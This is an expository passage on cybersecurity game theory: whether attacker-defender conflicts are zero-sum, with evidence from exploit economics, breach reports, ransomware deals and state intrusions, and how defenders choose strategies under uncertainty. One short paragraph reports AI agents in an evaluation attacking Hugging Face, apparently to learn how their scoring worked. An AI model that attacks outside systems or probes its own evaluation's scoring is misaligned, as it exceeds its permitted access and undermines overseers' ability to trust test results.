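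A defender may not need to know why an attacker avoids a target. If he always acts as if capture carried a penalty of 4.5, she can place her patrols on that basis and get the same result as if the penalty were real. Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, who computed a defence from the weights they had estimated for online workers and tested it against the intelligence experts, support this. In all 22 games, it earned the defender more than the best defence against a perfectly rational attacker, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. A model of one group's biased choices was therefore useful against a rather different group, even though its weights were not anyone's true payoffs.

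Yang and colleagues also tested maximin, the strategy a defender would choose if she assumed the game was zero-sum. In all seven of their games, the strategies based on quantal response earned her significantly more on average than maximin did, although maximin usually had the best worst case.

But a bias substitutes well for a payoff only while the situation stays similar. When Nguyen and colleagues moved to games with 24 gates and nine guards, the old weights still worked, but less well. They compared their defence with one that limits the damage from unexpected choices. With the old weights, their defence was significantly better in 8 of 22 games and significantly worse in 3. After they re-estimated the weights from choices in the larger games, it was better in 11 and worse in 1.

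The substitute is even less reliable when the defender changes the payoffs instead of the patrols. Suppose attackers follow the weights estimated from the eight-gate games, and she increases the penalty for capture at one gate by 5 points. Attacks there fall by 53% relative to attacks on any other gate, whatever the coverage. An analyst who assumed that attackers respond to average payoffs, with λ = 0.76, would underestimate the penalty's effect at lightly guarded gates and overestimate it at well-guarded ones, predicting a fall of 32% at 10% coverage and 90% at 60% coverage.

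A defender can also exploit an intruder's sunk-cost bias, for instance by planting a worthless file that takes hours to open. To predict how long he will keep trying to open it, she needs to know how much time he has already spent, and she can't learn that from a log that records only his targets.

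## What recorded attacks show about attackers' objectives

Real attackers rarely explain what they want, so researchers have to infer it from records of attacks. These records contradict the zero-sum assumption if they show that both sides prefer the same one of two outcomes, or that one side has a preference between them and the other is indifferent.

### Attackers who avoid work

Attackers care how much effort an attack takes, but their victims usually don't. A company that loses a database suffers the same loss whether the intruder spent a month writing a new tool or reused an old one. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) studies how effort influences "mass attackers", who go after large numbers of ordinary machines instead of a few chosen victims.

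These attackers need *exploits*, pieces of code that take advantage of flaws in software. Earlier research had found that mass attacks on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 known flaws, although security standards often assume that someone will eventually exploit every serious one. Allodi and colleagues explain the small number by assuming that a new exploit is expensive to develop and that an old one costs almost nothing to keep using.

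In their model, an attacker already has an exploit that works on many machines. The owners patch these machines at rate μ, so after t days only a fraction e^(−μt) of them are still vulnerable. A new exploit costs C to develop, earns r from each machine, and works on G machines that the old one can't reach. If the attacker discounts future income at rate δ, he does best to introduce the new exploit after

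T = (1/δ) × ln(C/r − Gδ/(μ + δ))

days, provided that the expression in brackets is at least 1. Suppose both rates are 1% a day, which means that owners patch 90% of the machines in about 230 days, and that the exploit costs as much as 1,000 machines earn. If it reaches no new machines, he waits 691 days. If it reaches 1,800 he waits 461 days, and if it reaches 1,980 he waits 230. His victims' losses affect his decision only if they change r.

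Allodi and colleagues predicted from the model that mass attackers would use only one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new exploits. They tested these predictions on records that Symantec's security software had collected from more than a million machines, covering up to three years and ending in 2013. The data set has about 2.3 million entries, each describing two successive attacks on the same kind of machine.

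If attackers use one exploit per version, the second attack should usually target the same flaw as the first, sometimes a flaw in a different version of the program, and almost never a different flaw in the same version. Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common in all four groups of software. The rest of the predicted order held for plug-ins, but the results for servers were too close to rank. The order was reversed for Internet Explorer because of a single pair of flaws. The exploit for one was largely a copy of the exploit for the other, so it took almost no work to develop. This fits the theory, although the researchers found the explanation only after seeing the data.

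The evidence for the second prediction is less direct. An exploit that is easy to develop can be worth developing even if it reaches fewer machines, so the model implies that attackers will use it on fewer. After allowing for other differences, Allodi and colleagues found that attacks on easy flaws reached about 37% fewer machines. The data fit the third prediction well. A machine's next attack became more likely to use a different flaw than the same one only after about 800 days, and about 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

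In the model, the time between attacks, the difficulty of the exploit and the damage it can do account for less than 2% of the variation in how many machines attackers hit, or 13% once the analysis includes the machines' location and history. The researchers couldn't tell whether the same attacker was behind both attacks in a pair. A shortage of people able to write exploits could produce a similar pattern, though the researchers doubt that explanation because criminals trade exploits in competitive markets.

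More recent data show the same reliance on old flaws. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and other records of attackers' activity, examines 991 flaws that attackers had used in the past year. Attackers targeted nearly half of these flaws almost every day, and 80% of those frequent targets dated from before 2024. Verizon warns that AI tools could change this pattern by making new exploits easier to develop, which would mean a lower C in the model. Between March 2025 and February 2026, however, 793 malicious users of Anthropic's AI models mostly sought help with familiar methods. The median technique was already used by 55 known malicious programs.

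An attacker's development costs make the game non-zero-sum, but a zero-sum model can still predict what both sides will do. Suppose a new server and an old one are worth 4 and 2 to the attacker, and the defender loses the same amounts if he gets in. The exploit for the new server costs him 3 to develop, so if neither server is defended he prefers the old one, which earns him 2 instead of 1. Subtracting 3 from the defender's loss whenever the new server is attacked makes the game zero-sum without changing her best coverage, as subtracting constants did in the earlier two-target game. But the adjusted game understates her loss from attacks on the new server, so an analyst would be wrong to conclude from it that the old server matters more to her.

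### Motives in breach reports

Most recorded attackers are after money. Complex intrusions are the largest category of breaches in Verizon's data, at 60% of the total. The motive was financial in 88% of them and espionage in 12%. These shares vary by industry, and some breaches have more than one motive.

| Industry | Financial | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 99% | 2% |
| Finance and insurance | 98% | 3% |
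| Manufacturing | 87% | 15% |
| Education | 78% | 21% |

The recorded mix of motives also depends on who keeps the records. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) attributes at least 52% of attacks with known motives to extortion or ransomware, and 4% to espionage alone. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, which covers attacks on the European Union's institutions and the organisations around them, attributes 38% of activity to espionage and preparation for later attacks, and 30% to crime. A defender's starting estimate of her attacker's motive should therefore come from the records of organisations like her own.

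Knowing who an attacker is doesn't necessarily reveal their objective. According to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, Verizon's previous report found an espionage motive in 74% of incidents involving state-sponsored attackers and a financial motive in 28%.

These labels reveal little about whether the conflict is zero-sum. A thief who empties a company's bank account gains roughly what the company loses. A spammer who uses its computers may cost it almost nothing, while an attacker who encrypts its files for ransom may cause losses far larger than anything he earns. All three count as financially motivated. Analysts also usually have to infer the motive from what the attacker took and who they think he was.

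Some attackers' aims fit none of the usual categories. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) for the research organisation METR.

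### What criminals gain and what victims lose

Victims and defenders often lose far more than criminals earn. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson et al., 2012) describes a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. The network earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. Even if we attribute only a third of that spending to this network, it cost over a hundred times what its owners made.

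The size of the gap between a defender's loss and an attacker's gain doesn't show whether a game is zero-sum, because a change of units can remove any constant ratio between the two sides' payoffs. Researchers sometimes treat such a gap as proof that a game is not zero-sum. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2025) does so for its own model, on the grounds that a defender's lost reputation or downtime can't be equated with the attacker's benefit. Its game is not zero-sum because, when no attack comes, the defender is better off if she has put defences in place, but the attacker gets 0 either way.

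The zero-sum assumption is less plausible when the ratio of others' losses to the criminal's gain changes from one crime to another. Suppose a criminal can either send spam, which costs others 100 dollars for every dollar he earns, or steal from bank accounts, which costs them 1 dollar for every dollar he takes. He would rather steal 2 dollars than earn 1 from spam, and society would also prefer the theft, since it would lose 2 dollars instead of 100. Two sides in a zero-sum game never prefer the same outcome, so measuring their gains and losses in different units cannot make this game zero-sum.

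The ratio of victims' losses to attackers' gains is hard to measure for ransomware, in which a gang encrypts or steals a victim's data and demands payment. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of recovering from an attack at 1.7 million dollars, excluding any ransom. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* reports that 23% of the victims advised by the company Coveware paid in that quarter, and that the average payment was about 377,000 dollars, or about 87,000 dollars per case when those who did not pay are included. On these figures, victims spent about 20 times as much on recovery as the gangs earned.

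Three quarters later, the same calculation gives a ratio of only about 5. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the average payment had risen to $1.88 million, mainly because a few victims, including prominent law firms, paid very large sums to keep stolen files private. The median payment was only $150,000. Sophos and Coveware also count different victims, so neither ratio is reliable enough to serve as k in a zero-sum model.

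### Ransom deals

Ransom deals are better evidence than the gap, because both sides can prefer a deal to no deal. Suppose a company would have to spend $1.7 million to rebuild its systems from scratch, but only $0.3 million if the gang supplied the key to its encrypted files. Any ransom below $1.4 million would then leave both the company and the gang better off than if the files stayed encrypted.

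| Outcome, in millions of dollars | Gang | Company |
|---|---|---|
| No payment, data lost | 0 | −1.7 |
| Company pays 0.5 and gets the key | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Company pays 1.0 and gets the key | 1.0 | −1.3 |

The gang and the company both rank the outcome in the first row last, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Only their bargaining over the price is zero-sum, because every extra dollar for the gang is a dollar less for the company.

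Victims do make such deals, but less often than before. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19% of victims paid in the second quarter of 2026, down from 28% in early 2024. Its figures are based on cases handled by Coveware, which Veeam owns. Verizon finds that 31% paid in 2025. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* cites the blockchain analysts Chainalysis, who estimate that 28.8% paid that year, down from 63.8% in 2024.

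A payment shows what the victim believed, but that belief may have been false. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept stolen data that victims had paid it to delete. A victim who pays for deletion may end up worse off than one who refuses, so the payment does not prove that both sides benefited. Payments for working decryption keys are the best evidence of a shared interest because, as Veeam notes, the victim can check at once whether a key works.

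The low payment rate doesn't support the zero-sum assumption either. A company with good backups may not need the decryption key, and one that expects the gang to cheat has no reason to pay for the gang's promise. When gangs stole data without encrypting it, only 15% of victims paid. The rest refused because they expected too little in return, and many might have accepted a cheap deal they could trust.

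Gangs set their prices with this in mind. Suppose a gang demands $100,000 and 30% of victims pay, so it averages $30,000 per victim. If it demanded $400,000 and only 5% paid, it would average $20,000. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes high-volume gangs such as Akira, which ask for less than other gangs and get paid more often than average. The gang that threatened the law firms took the opposite approach and attacked victims who would pay a great deal because exposure would harm them so much.

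Both approaches give gangs a reason to prefer victims who have a lot to lose. A gang may therefore rank targets roughly by how much each victim would lose, and a zero-sum model may predict its choice fairly well. The model fails once the gang is inside the network and the two sides could still make a deal. It also fails if some victims would lose a lot but can't or won't pay, since the gang then has little reason to attack them.

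Extortion gangs do harm to get paid, and a gang that could get the same money without doing harm would have no reason to do it. An analyst who saw only what happened inside victims' networks could easily mistake extortion for sabotage, because four out of five victims in Coveware's cases didn't pay, so in most cases the gang did damage and got nothing for it. A gang may publish the files of a victim who doesn't pay so that the next victim takes its threats seriously. Verizon suggests that falling payment rates also help explain why gangs now try to cause as much disruption as possible, since this puts victims under more time pressure.

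The gangs' own lists of victims are also misleading. When Verizon matched these lists to known payments, the median gang had received a payment from only about 9% of the victims it named. Some gangs repost old breaches or invent new ones to look more successful, and victims who pay quickly may never be listed. An analyst who relied on the lists would see too many attacks that seem pointless and miss some of the payments that would explain them.

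### Spies, saboteurs and Volt Typhoon

Governments spy on each other's networks, damage them, and sometimes break in early so that they can do damage later. Even espionage is usually not zero-sum. Suppose a spy copies a manufacturer's designs using software that might also crash its production line. The spy doesn't want a crash, because it would invite an investigation. If the stoppage would be expensive enough, the manufacturer would also prefer an undetected theft to a crash.

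In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners reported that Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to China, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis or war. It had not yet disrupted anything, so they had to infer its objective from its targets and behaviour.

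The agencies argued that neither the choice of targets nor the intruders' behavior fitted ordinary espionage. A water utility holds few secrets of interest to a foreign government, but cutting off its supply could cause serious harm. The intruders had kept their access to some networks for at least five years, repeatedly stealing passwords to maintain it. They had also collected documents about industrial control equipment, which are more useful for planning sabotage than for learning about American policy.

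The strength of this evidence depends on how often spies also choose these targets and behave in this way. Suppose an analyst initially considers espionage three times as likely as preparation for sabotage. If a saboteur is ten times as likely as a spy to do so, the probability of sabotage rises from 25% to 77%. If he is only three times as likely, it rises to 50%. The agencies presumably also had secret intelligence, so outsiders can't fully check whether their confidence was justified.

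Some of the targets would have been useful for spying. The group was active in Guam, where the United States has important military bases, and access to communications networks there could reveal troop movements. Long-term access would also let the group decide later how to use it, and the group may have had both purposes. China has publicly denied responsibility, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials made remarks at a private meeting in Geneva that American participants took as an indirect admission and as a warning about US support for Taiwan.

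If that interpretation is right, the access is partly a deterrent, and deterrence requires some shared interest. China might prefer to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan without any sabotage, and the United States might prefer staying out to suffering blackouts at home. A zero-sum model would not allow both sides to prefer the same outcome. It would treat every blackout as a gain for China, whatever retaliation followed, which would make it hard to explain why the group had waited five years.

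### Whether rival states respond to each other

Studies of how rivals react to each other's attacks also provide evidence about their objectives. Threatening to retaliate is pointless in a zero-sum conflict because each side already does whatever harms the other most, so it has nothing worse to threaten and no reason to hold back. If states answer cyber attacks in kind but show restraint when their rivals do, they probably share an interest in limiting the conflict.

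In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 active rivalries between states from 2001 to 2011, and most of it was minor. They interpret this as restraint, which would count against the zero-sum assumption. But their data include only publicly known incidents, so they omit undiscovered espionage. Some states may also have lacked the skill to do more.

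In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov studied cyber attacks and physical fighting in the early years of the war in Ukraine. They found a pattern of action and reaction in the physical fighting but not between the two sides' cyber attacks, which also had little or no effect on the fighting. They conclude that hackers on both sides had trouble responding to battlefield events, let alone influencing them.

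The lack of retaliation in cyberspace is compatible with a zero-sum conflict. When both sides randomise in equilibrium, each adapts to how often the other attacks, and its next move need not depend on the other's last one. The lack of retaliation is equally compatible with both sides wanting to retaliate but needing months to prepare an attack. It is therefore not evidence for the zero-sum assumption, although clear evidence of retaliation would have counted against that assumption.

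### Estimating an intruder's preferences from computer logs

Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn an individual attacker's priorities from his actions inside a machine. They model the attacker as a lone decision-maker dealing with a computer, with no defender and no zero-sum assumption.

The researchers first link the events in a log into a graph showing which programs started other programs, wrote files or contacted outside addresses. They then search the graph for patterns matching eight kinds of action, such as gaining access or deleting evidence. This reduces gigabytes of records to a short sequence of actions. They assume that the attacker's reward for each action is a weighted sum of six features.

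| Feature | Main action that counts towards it |
|---|---|
| Discoverability | Downloading tools onto the machine |
| Attributability | Contacting a server that the attacker controls |
| Sophistication | Gaining full control with the first break-in |
| Impact | Acquiring greater privileges after breaking in |
| Evasion | Deleting evidence |
| Duration | Staying to steal data |

The attacker's choices follow quantal response, and the value of an action includes what it makes possible later. The program searches for the six weights that best explain the sequence, taking into account how plausible each set of weights was beforehand. Shinde and Doshi also estimated the weights with a second method that doesn't need a model of how each action changes the machine's state.

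Shinde and Doshi applied both methods to six attacks from an exercise run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which professional testers imitated advanced attackers. The attack sequences ranged from 7 to 55 actions. In five attacks, the features the first method ranked highest were exactly those Shinde and Doshi expected from accounts of the attack. In the sixth, the top-ranked features also included evasion, which was reasonable because that attacker had deleted a file to avoid detection. The two methods produced similar rankings, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.94.

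This agreement shows that the weights summarise the attackers' actions well, but not that they describe what the attackers wanted. Shinde and Doshi note that an attacker's true preferences are usually unknown, so they took the expected features from what the attackers had done. If an attacker deleted evidence, for example, they expected evasion to rank highly. Both methods also used the same actions and the same six features, so they could agree and both be wrong.

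In all six attacks, discoverability and attributability were among the highest-ranked features. This is probably because the attackers couldn't do the job without downloading tools and contacting their servers, which left evidence that could identify them. An analyst who took the weights at face value would conclude that the attackers liked leaving evidence and being identifiable. Their victims would have wanted this too, so the analyst would reject the zero-sum assumption for the wrong reason.

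The method can also make failure look like lack of interest. In one attack, the intruder didn't gain greater privileges or delete the file he had downloaded, and the program gave impact and evasion negative weights. He may not have wanted to do these things, or he may not have been able to, and the log of a single attack isn't enough to tell which. Experiments have similarly shown that differences in attackers' beliefs or psychology can look like differences in their goals.

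Including the defender would help with some of these problems. Suppose one intruder deletes his files because he expects an inspection, and another does so out of habit. Their logs look the same, but if the defender visibly stopped inspecting, only the first would stop deleting. Shinde and Doshi hope to use the weights as signatures that identify attackers even when their tools change. To test this, they would need several attacks by the same people on machines with different defences, but they analysed each of the six attacks separately.

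### Conflicts that come close to zero-sum

Some attackers want to cause harm for its own sake, or at least for the advantage it gives them in a war. The clearest examples are attacks with wipers, programs that destroy data and make computers unusable. Several wipers struck Ukrainian organisations around the time of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. When an attacker wipes an enemy government's computers, the aim is the enemy's loss, and no payment would make both sides prefer to restore the data.

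Checking whether a victim could have made a deal with the attacker can help an analyst tell sabotage from extortion. NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in June 2017, looked like ransomware and demanded 300 dollars from each victim. But it had no working way to restore the files, even for victims who paid. A gang that wanted money would have had good reason to provide one, since news that paying didn't work would soon discourage other victims from paying. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military.

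Even NotPetya was not exactly zero-sum. It spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Russia and Ukraine would presumably both have preferred the same attack without the damage to Russian companies. A saboteur may also use up an exploit or lose access to a network that he could have used later, and this loss may not matter to his victim. The zero-sum assumption is therefore a good approximation only if such side effects are small compared with the damage the attacker intends.

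A narrow contest can be zero-sum even when the wider conflict is not. Suppose the only question is whether a defender detects an intruder on one machine. There are only two outcomes and each side prefers a different one, so a change of units can always make their payoffs sum to zero, however unequal the stakes. A detection system that either catches a piece of malware or misses it can fit this description.

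A third outcome, such as detection after an hour, can break this condition. If most of the damage happens in the first hour, both sides may prefer a gamble between immediate detection and no detection to certain detection after an hour. The same problem arose earlier with the petty theft and the catastrophe. False alarms can also break the condition, as they did in Maqbool and colleagues' game.

Combining several narrow contests causes a similar problem. Suppose an intruder gains 1 from taking over either a payroll server or a printer, while the defender loses 5 if he gets the server and 1 if he gets the printer. The contest over each machine is zero-sum, but only if payoffs are measured in different units for each. If the intruder is sure to take over one of the two, he doesn't care which, but the defender would much rather lose the printer. A zero-sum model could therefore describe how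 both sides behave on either machine and still be wrong about which machine the intruder will choose.

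## Choosing a defence when the attacker's objective is uncertain

A defender may never find out what her attacker wants, but she still has to place her patrols. She can do so safely by assuming the game is zero-sum, even if she doesn't believe it is.

### What maximin guarantees

In the game with two patrols, the defender loses 4, 3 or 2 from a successful attack, depending on the target. Her maximin strategy covers these targets with probabilities 10/13, 9/13 and 7/13, respectively, so her expected loss from an attack is 12/13 however the attacker chooses his target. She can calculate both the strategy and the expected loss from her own losses alone. The best argument for the zero-sum assumption is that she can plan as if the attacker wanted to hurt her as much as possible, and the guarantee still holds if he wants something else.

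This guarantee only caps her average loss per attack. She still loses 4 if an attack on target 1 succeeds, and the guarantee does not limit the number of attacks.

A defender who relies on maximin can also ignore the attacker's attitude to risk. In *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015) consider a defender who knows the attacker's payoffs but not how risk-averse he is, and who plans for the worst case. They prove that maximin is her best plan in a zero-sum game. The attacker might be risk-neutral, in which case he chooses the target that is worst for her, so no other attitude to risk can make her worst case worse.

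In other games, ignoring the attacker's attitude to risk can be disastrous. In one of their examples, one guard protects two targets. The attacker gains 1 from a success at target 1 and 2 from a success at target 2, and loses 1 if captured at either. The defender gains 1 from a capture and loses 1 from a success at target 2. Her loss from a success at target 1 can be any size, so suppose it is 100. Her Stackelberg coverage is 40% at target 1 and 60% at target 2, which makes the targets equally good for a risk-neutral attacker. By the usual convention, he breaks the tie in her favour and attacks target 2, and she averages 0.2. A risk-averse attacker prefers the smaller but likelier reward at target 1, and she averages −59.6. Maximin coverage, with the guard at target 1 about 98% of the time, would have guaranteed her an average of at least −0.96.

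In simulations with 50 targets, the defender earned most from a strategy designed for every possible degree of risk aversion, followed by one based on ranges for the attacker's payoffs, then maximin, then ordinary Stackelberg coverage. The differences shrank as the players' payoffs became more opposed and disappeared when the game was zero-sum.

*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) studies attackers whose payoffs also depend on conditions that nobody knows in advance. A risk-averse attacker may spread his attacks to hedge against this uncertainty. In a model based on data from Lobéké National Park, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and a defender who allowed for attitudes to risk could do better than one who ignored them.

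### What the guarantee costs

Suppose the attacker values the three targets at 2, 3 and 4. Against maximin coverage he attacks target 3, and the defender loses 12/13. If she knew his values, she could set coverage close to 7/13, 9/13 and 10/13. He would still attack target 3, but she would lose only about 6/13, half her loss under maximin coverage.

The plan with the smaller loss is fragile because at exactly 7/13, 9/13 and 10/13 he is indifferent, and if he attacks target 1 she loses 24/13. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) shows that this is typical. It proves that when both players' payoffs are drawn at random, with probability one the leader's best commitment is either not randomised or unstable, meaning that the follower has another reply that is equally good for him but worse for her. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because replies that give him the same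 payoff also give her the same payoff.

In the three-target game, the defender can make target 3 better for the attacker than the others by 0.1, which raises her loss only from 0.46 to 0.50. This protects her against small errors in her estimates of his values, but not against an attacker who really prefers target 1.

### When the defender misjudges her own losses

The maximin guarantee depends on the defender using her own true losses. Suppose she is unsure of them, assumes that the game is zero-sum, and uses the attacker's values of 2, 3 and 4 instead. She will cover the targets with probabilities 7/13, 9/13 and 10/13 and believe that her expected loss can't exceed 12/13. But her true loss at target 1 is 4, so her expected loss from an attack there is 6/13 × 4, or 24/13, which is twice what she believed was the maximum.

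This coverage is almost the same as the one that steered the attacker to target 3. They differ because a defender who knows both sets of values deliberately makes target 3 a little more attractive, while a defender who thinks all three attacks would harm her equally has no reason to do so.

If the defender can put an upper limit on each loss, she can again guarantee a limit on her average loss. Suppose her losses at three targets might be 4, 3 and 2 or might be 2, 3 and 4. She can plan for the higher figure at each target, which gives 4, 3 and 4. Her maximin coverage is then 70%, 60% and 70%, and her average loss can't exceed 1.2 in either case. This is more than the 12/13 she could guarantee if she knew her losses, but much less than the 24/13 she could lose by planning for the wrong set.

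### Ranges, regret and probabilities

A defender who partly knows the attacker's objective has several options. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, assume that she knows her own payoffs exactly but knows only a range for each of the attacker's. For any coverage, they find every target that could be his best choice for some values within those ranges, then assume that he attacks the one that hurts her most. She chooses the coverage whose worst case is least bad for her.

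In the three-target game, suppose the defender estimates that the targets are worth 2, 3 and 4 to the attacker and knows that a failed attack is worth 0 to him.

| Possible error in each value | Coverage of targets 1, 2 and 3 | Highest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54, 0.69, 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.56, 0.71, 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 25% | 0.60, 0.73, 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.71, 0.71, 0.57 | 0.86 |
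| 60% or more | 0.77, 0.69, 0.54 | 0.92 |

Even a rough estimate of the attacker's objective helps the defender. With errors of up to 25%, she still avoids more than half the loss from playing safe. Once the errors can reach 60%, she can no longer rule out an attack on any target, so the method gives her maximin coverage.

Kiekintveld and colleagues' algorithm solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact method needed for 300 targets. In simulations where the attacker's payoffs varied around known averages, a defender who treated those averages as exact did poorly in every case.

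Using a separate range for each payoff can make the defender too cautious when the errors are related. Qian and colleagues give an example with two targets, each covered half the time. Target 2 offers the attacker a larger reward and a smaller penalty, so he will attack it whatever his attitude to risk. But if the defender allows each payoff to be off by 1 independently, she has to prepare for an attack on either target.

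A second approach is *minimax regret*. Regret is the difference between what the defender loses and what she would have lost had she known the attacker's objective. She chooses the coverage whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the attacker values the three targets either at 2, 3 and 4 or at 4, 3 and 2, which are also the defender's losses. If she knew which attacker she faced, she would lose 0.46 to the first and 0.92 to the second. If she covers the targets with probabilities 0.72, 0.62 and 0.66, she loses 0.67 or 1.14, so her regret is 0.21 in both cases. Maximin would give her no regret against the second attacker but 0.46 against the first.

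Minimising regret is useful when one extreme possibility would otherwise determine the defender's plan. *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) uses minimax regret rather than planning for the worst outcome when the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, because the resulting strategy stays close to the best one at every plausible budget. De Nittis and Trovò describe ARROW, a wildlife-protection method that minimises regret over payoff ranges and allows for imperfectly rational attackers. ARROW focuses on zero-sum games, where uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs is also uncertainty about the defender's.

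The third approach is to give each attacker type a probability and minimise the average loss. For the same two types, the best coverage depends on the probability the defender gives to the type that values the targets at 2, 3 and 4. Below 46%, she should play maximin. Between 46% and 82%, she should cover the targets with probabilities close to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.70. Above 82%, she should rely fully on steering the attacker to target 3. Maximin can therefore be the best choice even for a defender who isn't especially cautious.

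*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) uses such probabilities to protect networks of small energy sources that an operator runs as one plant. Its defender starts with a probability for each attacker profile and adapts as she detects attacks. But Qian and colleagues think defenders in many security settings can't find good starting probabilities. Games with many attacker types are also hard to solve.

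The table compares the methods in the three-target game. The last two columns give the defender's average loss if the attacker values the targets at 2, 3 and 4, and her highest average loss across all objectives he might have.

| Method | What she must know about him | What it protects against | Loss if values are 2, 3, 4 | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Nothing | Any objective | 0.92 | 0.92 |
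| Payoff ranges (25%) | A range for each payoff | Any values within the ranges | 0.67 | 1.60 |
| Minimax regret | A list of types or ranges | Missing a much better plan | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| Probabilities (46–82%) | A list of types and their odds | A high loss on average | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Full commitment | His exact payoffs | Nothing, if they are wrong | 0.46 | 1.85 |

However the defender estimates the attacker's payoffs, the most accurate estimate isn't always the most useful. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) shows that errors of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose an attacker values two targets at 0.7 and 0.3, and a defender with one guard loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. If she estimates his values at 0.6 and 0.4, he attacks the first target and she loses 0.4 on average.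 If she estimates them at 0.8 and 0.2, he attacks the second and she loses 0.8 on average. When her losses equal his true values, she loses 0.28 and 0.24 from the same two errors, so the direction of the error matters much less.

Perrault and colleagues therefore train their model of the attacker to maximise the defender's estimated payoff instead of predictive accuracy. On data from human participants, the standard approach predicted attacks better but gave the defender a lower payoff. Their method helped most when the defender had little data and the attacker's values varied widely.

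### Quantal commitment as insurance

All these calculations assume that the attacker makes no mistakes. If the defender covers the targets with probabilities of exactly 7/13, 9/13 and 10/13, they are equally good to an attacker who values them at 2, 3 and 4. If he follows quantal response, he will therefore attack each of them a third of the time, however rational he is. The defender then loses 14/13 on average, more than she would with maximin.

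The defender can instead choose the best coverage against a quantal attacker. If the attacker's rationality parameter λ is 10, covering the targets with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 is close to optimal. Target 3 is now clearly his best choice, and she loses 0.63. With the same coverage, she loses 0.60 if he is in fact perfectly rational, and 0.91 if λ is only 2, which is still slightly less than she would lose with maximin.

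In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of insurance on simulated networks of 8 and 16 machines, with weaknesses taken from a public database of software flaws. The defender chose where to place decoys. They computed her best strategy for six assumed values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, and tested each strategy against attackers whose true λ was each of those six values. With two networks and two versions of a standard severity score, this made 144 combinations, and the quantal strategy beat ordinary Stackelberg coverage in all of them.

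The gains were often small. On the larger network, with the newer severity scores, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points when the defender was losing about 77. Under ordinary Stackelberg coverage, five machines were equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender assumed he would choose one that suited her. A quantal attacker instead spread his attacks over all five. With the older scores, the same optimism did much more harm. The defender expected to lose 63 points and lost about 80, whereas with the quantal strategy for λ = 2 she lost about 66 against an attacker with that λ.

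Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175% in 25 variations of the larger game. In the main tests of the same network, the gains were under 1% of the defender's loss with the newer scores and about 18% in the example with the older ones. The variations use different payoff scales, and a percentage gain depends on where zero falls on the scale, so the differences in points are a better guide.

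This protection also worked against some attackers who didn't follow quantal response. A strategy designed for λ = 2 did better than ordinary Stackelberg coverage against 12 of 18 simulated attackers, about the same against two, and slightly worse against four, all of whom usually or always picked a single best target. Averaging over the possible values of λ, or planning for the worst of them, gave almost the same results as fixing λ at 2.

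However, these tests varied only how the attacker chose and kept his objective fixed. In the three-target game, the defender still loses 1.6 with coverage of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 if the attacker really prefers target 1. Quantal commitment protects her only against his mistakes in choosing a target, so she needs one of the other methods in case she is wrong about his objective.

### Overestimating what the attacker knows

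Pessimism about the attacker's knowledge can also hurt the defender. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) trained two automated defenders on simulated networks of 50 machines. In both cases, the attacker's objective was to spread ransomware, and he won by controlling more than 80% of the network. The "optimistic" defender trained against an attacker who could see only the machines he controlled and their neighbours, while the "pessimistic" defender trained against one who could see everything the defender could.

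Each defender trained on 3,000 simulated attacks, and the researchers then tested it on 500 in each setting. The optimistic defender did better on average. The pessimistic defender used its most heavily penalised action, restoring a machine to its original state, in 42% of its moves, compared with 33% for the optimistic one, and spent fewer moves making machines harder to attack. Both did well against a scripted attacker that neither had faced in training.

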